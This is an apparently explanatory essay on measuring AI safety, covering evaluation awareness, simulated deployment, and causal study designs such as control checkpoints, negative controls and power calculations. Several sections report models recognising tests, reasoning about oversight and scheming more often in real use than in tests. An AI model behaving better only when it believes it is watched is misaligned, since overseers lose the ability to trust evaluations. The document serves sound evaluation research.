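Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Evaluation Differential* that an average score cannot show how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use. They define the Evaluation Differential as a behaviour's average score in test-like settings minus its average score in settings like ordinary use, with the same tasks in both. A model that misbehaves in 9.2% of tests and 20% of comparable real cases has a differential of −10.8 percentage points.

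The proof compares two models on a score that weights tests and use equally. One model always shows the behaviour in tests and never in use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both average 50%, but the differential between tests and use is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second. More runs would make the average more precise, but it still could not be used to tell the two models apart.

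The proof is correct, but it assumes a score that averages over both tests and use, and most safety benchmarks contain only tests. The conclusion still holds, simply because such a score includes no observations of use. If a model misbehaves in 5% of tests, its rate in use could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the differential anything from +5 to −95 points. The score can't rule out any of these values, but that doesn't make them all likely. If nothing leads a model to behave differently in tests, its differential may be close to zero.

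An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the two settings separately, but this assumes that the tasks are comparable, the grader treats identical answers alike, and the imitation of ordinary use is convincing. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that this is impossible for tasks that exist only as tests. A measured difference may also have a cause other than recognition. They cite an AISI study of sycophancy in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

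How much the gap between behaviour in tests and in use matters depends on the claim. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the claim that it *can* do so still holds, but a claim that misconduct stays below some limit in use may not. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in use, the true rate is 25%, and the model fails a standard it seemed to meet comfortably. They apply this reasoning to the anti-scheming study and conclude that the reduction in tests cannot by itself establish a lasting reduction in use. Their reading is fair and close to Apollo Research's own.

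A larger test helps only if some of its cases resemble real use. Suppose a model always causes harm in one kind of situation and never elsewhere. This situation makes up half of real use but only one in 100,000 test cases, so a random set of 10,000 test cases has a 90% chance of containing none. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a lower limit on the error when such a test is used to estimate the rate of harm in real use. With these numbers, any method has an expected error of at least 11 percentage points in the worst case. The result assumes that the tester has no sample of real use. Twenty randomly chosen real conversations would almost certainly include the harmful situation.

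### Simulated deployment

In a large-scale OpenAI study using this idea, Williams and colleagues had a new model continue randomly selected real conversations. They also used three measures of awareness in GPT-5.2 to check whether models treated these simulations as tests.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, judges it to be a test | At least 98.9% | 5.38% |
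| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen (*metagaming*) | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The rates in simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures. This agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because the simulations begin with real conversations.

The three measures are not interchangeable. A model may not recognise a test while working on it, even if a copy of the model can classify the finished transcript. It may also reason about how someone will grade its answer without believing that the conversation is a test. The 62% to 76% figure therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 recognised a test, although such reasoning was more than 500 times as common in these tests as in real use. Some of the apparent recognition in real use was understandable, since users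 try out models informally and ask for help with school assignments.

Across three releases and 20 types of misconduct, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because forecasts that were always five times too high would correlate perfectly. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time, though the GPT-5.4 forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change.

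Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real software, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This suggests that better engineering could improve the method considerably.

The study does not show how much of the method's accuracy comes from preventing models from recognising tests. Its random samples predicted changes better than OpenAI's collection of difficult conversations, but those conversations also came from real use, and the study reports no awareness rates for them. Random sampling may have worked better because it represented ordinary use more closely. The forecasts also cover only part of ordinary use, since the researchers excluded business accounts, developers' own software and conversations with attached files.

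### What each method can establish

Developers can make tests more realistic, change awareness experimentally or measure misconduct in use. These methods answer different questions.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | How a model behaves with fewer signs of a test, including in rare or dangerous situations | Whether the model recognised the test without saying so |
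| Experimental changes to awareness | Whether awareness changes behaviour in a given test, and in which direction | How often the model misbehaves in use |
| Measurement in use | How often detectable misconduct happens with real users | Why the rate changed, and how often undetected misconduct occurs |

Realism is hardest to achieve when a model works with files, websites and other software. Williams and colleagues simulated such work using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding sessions. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator more information, such as the original code, that rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. This judge could no longer tell the two apart, but the model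 under test might detect differences that the judge missed.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning can misestimate the effect of test recognition. The model may still recognise the test after researchers remove a sentence about being tested, in which case the experiment underestimates that effect. The edit may also disturb the reasoning in other ways. Researchers can check for this with a negative control, such as removing an irrelevant passage of the same length.

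Measuring misconduct in use doesn't require imitating real users, but a fall in misconduct after a release doesn't prove that safety training caused it. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate varied more during a single release than between releases, partly because OpenAI also changed the models' instructions. Graders must also be able to recognise misconduct, which is difficult if a model deceives users and its reasoning doesn't reveal the deception. Developers can find harmful acts in the logs only after they have happened. For the most serious kinds of misconduct, they therefore have to rely on realistic tests and experiments, even though neither can measure the rate in use.

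## Study designs that isolate an intervention's effect

Most corrections address only one error. For example, rerunning an old model shows how much of an improvement comes from the choice of prompts, but not whether the grader changed. A study can prevent several errors at once if its groups start out alike and researchers measure them in the same way at the same time.

### Training the same model with and without the method

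To measure a safety method's effect, a developer can train some copies of one base model with the method and some without it. Both groups get the same number of training steps and, apart from the method, the same data. A tester then runs all the *checkpoints* (saved versions of the model) in the same week with the same harness, and graders see the outputs in random order without knowing which group each came from. General capability, practice with the test and changes in the grader then affect both groups alike.

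The developer needs several checkpoints per group because runs of the same recipe with different random *seeds* produce slightly different models. The seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the data. If failure rates typically vary by 3 percentage points around their average across seeds, two single runs will typically differ by about 4.2 points (3 × √2) even if the method does nothing. With five runs per group, the averages will typically differ by 1.9 points. Adding test prompts does not reduce this error, since it only measures the same models more precisely. The developer should report the average over all seeds, because reporting the best one reintroduces the winner's curse.

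The groups must match in everything except the method. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compares a new kind of safety training with an older one called SafePath. SafePath normally uses fewer training examples, so the researchers also trained it on the new method's prompts. The average harm rate was 11.5% for SafePath and 4.5% for the new method, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gap. SafePath was designed for a smaller training set, though, which could still matter.

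This design measures the intervention's effect on one base model and one set of tests. Researchers can't tell from it whether the intervention made the model behave better or only made it better at recognising tests. When the intervention is given to people instead of models, researchers have to rely on random assignment to make the groups alike. Random assignment doesn't correct for people refusing to take part, a problem METR found with programmers.

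### Starting both clocks at the same moment

Often the intervention is already in use and nobody assigned it at random. Researchers can then *emulate a trial* by describing the experiment they would have liked to run and choosing records that fit it. In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) specify the population, the intervention, the control, the outcome and the time at which follow-up starts. In their example, the population is intensive-care patients with sepsis. The intervention is albumin, a blood protein, given with a salt solution within 24 hours of admission, and the control is the salt solution alone. The outcome is death within 28 days.

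The starting time matters because of *immortal time bias*. Imagine that 1,000 customers open accounts with an AI company, which suspends 200 of them for misuse in the first month. At the start of the second month, 400 of the remaining 800 customers install an optional safety filter that has no effect. That month, the company suspends 80 accounts with the filter and 80 without, which is 20% of each group.

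An analyst who counts from the day the accounts opened finds that the company suspended 80 of 400 customers with the filter (20%) and 280 of 600 without it (47%). The filter is useless, but it seems to prevent more than half of suspensions because customers suspended in the first month couldn't install it and so all count as customers without it. If the analyst counts both groups from the start of the second month, the rate is 20% in each. Starting both groups at the same event also prevents lead-time bias, as long as the intervention can't make that event happen earlier.

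Measuring both groups from the same starting point does not make them alike. In the sepsis study, 3,559 of the 18,121 patients received albumin. Emergency admissions made up 31% of that group and 57% of the others. Doutreligne and colleagues could check their adjustments because randomised trials had already found that albumin has no average effect on deaths. Their estimates came closer to that result as they adjusted for more confounders. AI researchers rarely have a known answer to check their estimates against.

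The method assumes that the analyst has measured every important confounder, that some patients of every kind receive each treatment, and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. According to Doutreligne and colleagues, analysts can use the data to test only the second assumption.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much two groups changed over the same period:

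effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a company adds a filter to its American service in July but not to its Canadian one. The share of harmful answers falls from 8% to 5% in the United States and from 6% to 5% in Canada. Subtracting the Canadian change from the American change gives an estimated effect of −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. This subtraction cancels any constant difference between the two countries, so they can start at different levels. It also cancels any change that affects both equally, such as a new model.

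The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the filter the American rate would have changed by as much as the Canadian one. This change can be measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the starting rate. Canada's rate fell by one point, or a sixth. If the American rate would also have fallen by one point, the effect is −2 points, but if it would have fallen by a sixth, to 6.7%, the effect is −1.7 points. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the result.

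Nobody can observe what the American rate would have been without the filter, but an analyst can check whether the two rates moved together earlier. One way is to repeat the calculation with data from before July, as if the filter had arrived in April. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes such *placebo tests*, in which an analyst looks for an effect where none should exist. An apparent effect in April would cast doubt on the one in July. The test can't detect anything that happened only in the United States in July, such as an election campaign that changed what people asked. Regression to the mean would also produce a false effect if the company chose the American service because that service had just had an unusually bad month.

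### Fixing the main outcome in advance

A study of a useless safeguard that checks ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" improvement. Researchers can avoid this by naming one primary outcome before they see any data, and treating the rest as suggestions for later studies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends that testers also publish the harm categories, the smallest effect they want to detect, the method of sampling and the rule for deciding. (In a red-team evaluation, people or software try to make a model misbehave.)

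A preregistered study can still have a biased sample. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which studies safety instructions for groups of AI agents in 16 languages, registered its plan before the main experiment. But it first tried each candidate model three times per condition and kept only those that produced more than 1.2 times as much protective output with the instructions as without them. It replaced the one model that failed and disclosed the replacement, so readers can see that the results describe models that respond to such instructions. The results therefore can't show how common that response is.

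### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When a study isn't randomised, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unmeasured confounder would need to be to explain the result. For a confounder that a customer either has or lacks,

error = effect of the confounder on the outcome × difference in how common it is

Suppose customers who chose a filter have a harm rate 4 percentage points lower than similar customers who did not. Part of this gap could exist because customers without the filter include more hobbyists who enjoy testing a chatbot's limits. If hobbyists' harm rate is 10 points higher than other people's, with or without the filter, they would have to be 40 points more common among customers without the filter to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely if the groups differ by at most 10 points on any characteristic the analyst measured. However, even a 10-point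 difference in the share of hobbyists would account for a quarter of the apparent effect.

The *E-value* expresses the same idea in ratios. If the risk in one group is *R* times the risk in the other, it equals

*R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

For a doubled risk, the E-value is 3.4. A confounder could explain the doubling if it were linked to both the intervention and the outcome by risk ratios of 3.4, or by a weaker link to one and a stronger link to the other. Like the curve for hidden model versions, both calculations put a number on a vague doubt so that people can debate it, but neither can determine whether such a confounder exists.

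### Negative controls

A negative control is a test for an effect where the intervention should have none. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a good negative control must compare two things that have no causal link, and it must be open to the same bias as the main comparison.

Suppose a filter blocks only questions about weapons. Customers with the filter receive harmful answers about weapons in 4 of every 1,000 conversations, and customers without it in 10, so the rate is 60% lower with the filter. The filter can't affect rudeness, so the analyst also compares rude answers and finds 12 per 1,000 with the filter and 20 without, which is 40% lower. Customers with the filter evidently ask tamer questions. If this lowers both rates by the same proportion, it alone would have reduced harmful answers about weapons from 10 to 6 per 1,000.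 The filter then accounts for the drop from 6 to 4, a reduction of a third.

Rudeness here is a *negative-control outcome*. The analyst could also use a *negative-control exposure*, such as a new colour scheme that the company gave to similar customers. If customers with the new colours also receive fewer harmful answers about weapons, something other than the filter is affecting the results.

The second condition is harder to meet and easier to forget. Lost internet connections are also unrelated to the filter, but they don't depend on how tame a customer's questions are, so finding no difference in them would not be reassuring. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison.

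A null result from a negative control can also mislead because the sample is too small or because two biases cancel out. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) add in *Negative controls* that an association in a control can mislead too, because it may come from a measurement error that doesn't affect the main comparison. Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result. They also note that negative controls can be poor at detecting biases that hide an effect. A *positive control*, which is a comparison with a known effect, may work better for those biases.

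With many negative controls, researchers can estimate the typical size of the bias. Suppose 40 changes that should not affect a model's safety raise its safety score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A gain of 4 points from a new method is then only 1.3 standard deviations above the controls' average. That is weak evidence that the method works, even if the gain is significant under the usual test, which assumes that changes with no real effect average zero. This correction assumes that the method's result has the same biases as the controls, and it makes real effects easier to miss.

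### Simulated users who change with the treatment

Companies can test chatbots on simulated users instead of people. They prompt a language model to play someone, such as a 30-year-old man, and give an opinion of the chatbot. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that the simulated user may change when the chatbot does. That would undermine the design's appeal, which is that the same user can try both versions of a chatbot.

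A model simulating a user fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. If a fitness chatbot discusses training in technical terms, the model may play the man as a serious athlete, but if the chatbot speaks in general terms, it may play him as less active. A real man's fitness is set before he meets the chatbot, whereas the model fills in the simulated man's fitness afterwards, based on training text in which people who have technical conversations about exercise tend to be athletes.

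Suppose athletes rate any fitness chatbot at 8 out of 10 and inactive men rate any at 6. If the technical chatbot leads the model to play an athlete 80% of the time and the general one 30% of the time, the average ratings are 7.6 and 6.6. The technical chatbot seems a full point better, although the two are equally good. In general,

true effect = observed effect − average selection bias

where the selection bias is the difference that comes only from the change in who is answering.

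Lin and colleagues tested for this drift with negative-control outcomes. In one experiment, simulated American users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then answered a question about illegal immigration. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked about the user's race, citizenship, party and political views. In two other experiments, a chatbot recommended a book or a film in a positive or negative way. Across these experiments, most of the models gave noticeably different answers to the control questions in the two conditions.

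The researchers measured drift by the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. They acknowledge that chance alone keeps the measured distance above zero. With their usual 30 trials per user in each condition, a yes-or-no trait that comes up half the time would show a distance of about 0.10 even without drift. For Gemini 3 Flash, which had only five trials per user, the distance would be about 0.25.

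Some of the control questions are also doubtful. A statement about the border can't change anyone's race, but it might change a real person's answer to another control question, about terrorism. Part of the measured drift could therefore be the kind of response the experiment was meant to study.

To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated user for more details in both conditions, picked one of the two answers at random and added it to the description in both. In the survey, the drift shrank over repeated rounds, and the estimated effects changed at first and then settled. General details such as income and region initially made the drift worse in several models, while details closely related to the topic reduced it. The method had little effect with GPT-OSS-20B in the book and film experiments. Estimates that have settled may still be biased, and only an experiment with real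 people could show whether they are right.

### Swapping a patient's gender or just rephrasing the question

Researchers often test a model for bias by changing one detail in a prompt, but they can overestimate the bias if they don't also measure how often a neutral rewording changes the answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured both on 919 medical questions where the patient's gender should not matter. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the gender and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and rephrased one sentence, a difference well within chance. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

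When a study swaps gender in a text to test a model for bias, rephrasing the text without changing gender serves as a negative control. The rephrasing must change about as much text as the swap does. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when rephrasing altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%. If the rephrasing changed much less text than the gender swap, the effect of the larger edit would look like gender bias.

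The researchers then re-examined a published study in which changes of gender and writing style had seemed to affect medical advice. Only five of 120 comparisons remained significant against the matched rephrasing, and all five involved exclamations and other colourful language given to the smaller of two models. Asking the same question repeatedly was not a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than rephrasing did.

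The study used a positive control to check that the method could detect a real effect. It swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", and the two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. The negative result on medical advice is still limited, because each comparison used only 100 cases. Rephrasing can also change the meaning slightly, so a real effect must be larger to be detected.

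Two edits can change answers equally often even though only one puts a group at a disadvantage. Rephrasing might change 15% of answers at random, so that about as many patients gain treatment as lose it, while changing men to women might also change 15% but always towards less treatment. The researchers therefore also measured the direction of change, using biographies of professors and nurses. Swapping a biography to female made the models favour "professor" slightly less, by about half a unit of log-odds. In the larger model, the swap changed the final answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rephrasing did, so counting changed answers alone would have made a consistent bias look negligible.

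### Control training that turns out to work

A negative control can fail because it has an effect itself. In reinforcement learning, for example, rewarding answers at random should teach a model nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A developer who trained the model only with correct rewards would have credited them with the whole gain, although they raised the score just 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

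Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 to contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. Part of the MATH-500 gain also came from format, since the untrained Qwen model already did much better without the chat template used at the start of training. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise notes that prompt wording can substantially shift Qwen's starting score.

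Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards, because other researchers have also found them in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that trained two checkpoints of another model, OLMo-2, on exactly the same stored answers and random rewards. The experiment used 16 paired runs, and the outcomes differed between the checkpoints. Whether random rewards are a neutral control therefore depends on the model, so the safest comparison includes a third group with no further training.

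A single control rarely shows how much results vary by chance. *PRISM* (2026) tests whether pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction reduces unsafe actions. Its controls include pushes of the same size in three random directions, which it states are not a significance test. A chosen direction that was no better than random would still beat all three by chance one time in four. With 19 random directions, it would beat them all only one time in 20.

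### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a well-designed study can miss a real effect if it is too small. *Power* is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size. For two models tested on separate, independent prompts,

prompts per model = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power. At the usual 5% level, *a* is 1.64 if the tester looks only for an improvement and 1.96 if a change in either direction counts. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model in the first case and 4,670 in the second.

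Popular tests are much smaller. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so such a fall means about five harmful answers from one model and two or three from the other. Kaur estimates that AdvBench has 22.6% power to detect it, and that HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has 18.7%. These figures depend on the assumed harm rates, and about 430 prompts are enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

Test prompts are often variations on a few templates, which reduces the information they provide. If a test has *m* prompts per template, and results within a template have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

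1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 3,679 prompts become about 7,000.

A test that is too small to compare two models can still put an upper limit on one model's harm rate. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a clean result also depends on how hard the testers tried. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, as a positive control. If the procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure to find anything divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead, the odds fall by only a third.

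### One safety report from start to finish

A company announces that a new safety method has cut failures by 55%. It collected 500 prompts that its old model had failed, trained a new model with the method and found that the new model failed 45% of them. For comparison, the company's researchers then run the old model on the prompts again and train a control checkpoint from the same base model and data as the new one, leaving out only the safety method. To rule out a change of grader, they mix the outputs from all the runs and have one group of people grade them blind.

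| Run on the 500 prompts | Failure rate | Drop from the row above | Main cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, when the company chose the prompts | 100% | | |
| Old model, run again | 60% | 40 points | Selection of unlucky failures |
| Control checkpoint | 50% | 10 points | Other training |
| New model with the safety method | 45% | 5 points | The safety method |

Of the 55 points, 40 come from selection and 10 from other training, which leaves 5 for the method. Some of the 10 points may also be due to selection, because the prompts match the old model's consistent weaknesses. This is less of a problem for the last comparison, because the company did not use either model's failures to choose the prompts.

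The remaining 5 points may be partly due to chance. If the two models had answered separate sets of 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Because they answered the same prompts, the margin is smaller, about 4.4 points if their results have a correlation of 0.5. The lower end of the confidence interval would then be just above zero.

But the company trained only one checkpoint of each kind. If failure rates vary by 3 points from seed to seed, the margin of error grows to about 9 points, so the method's true effect could be anything from a 4-point increase in failures to a 14-point reduction. The company should train more checkpoints before it claims any effect.

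Researchers could make a larger study easier to interpret by adding a negative control, such as comparing the control model and the new model on arithmetic errors, which the safety method should not affect. If the new model also made fewer of those, the two training runs probably differed in some other way. To find out what the method does for customers, the company would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations, which contain few signs of a test.

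### Matching the check to the false pattern

| False pattern | Check that exposes it | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Safer users chose the safeguard | Random assignment or a negative-control outcome | The groups also differ on something the safeguard can't affect |
| The clock started earlier | A common starting point | The gain in time disappears |
| Only surviving accounts could receive the safeguard | Follow-up from the moment both groups were eligible | The groups fare equally well |
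| Rates were already falling everywhere | Difference-in-differences | The comparison group improves as much |
| Better monitoring found more incidents | A fixed search procedure or planted incidents | The detection rate has changed |
| The developer reported the best of many versions | New test items for the chosen version | The score falls |
| The test contains the old model's failures | A rerun of the old model | It now passes some of them |
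| Cases went missing | A log of exclusions and worst-case bounds | The bounds include no effect |
| Other training improved the model | A control checkpoint from the same base model | It improves as much |
| The model had practised for the test or seen its answers | Equal task training and new items of equal difficulty | The lead shrinks |
| The test, harness or grader changed | A bridging run or blinded regrading | An unchanged model's score moves |
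| The model recognised the test | Measurement in ordinary use | Misconduct is more common there |
| Any edit changes the answer | Harmless rephrasing of the same length | Answers change as often |
| Simulated users differ between conditions | Questions about fixed traits | Race or citizenship shifts with the treatment |
| The study reported one lucky outcome out of many | A primary outcome fixed in advance | The primary outcome shows no effect |
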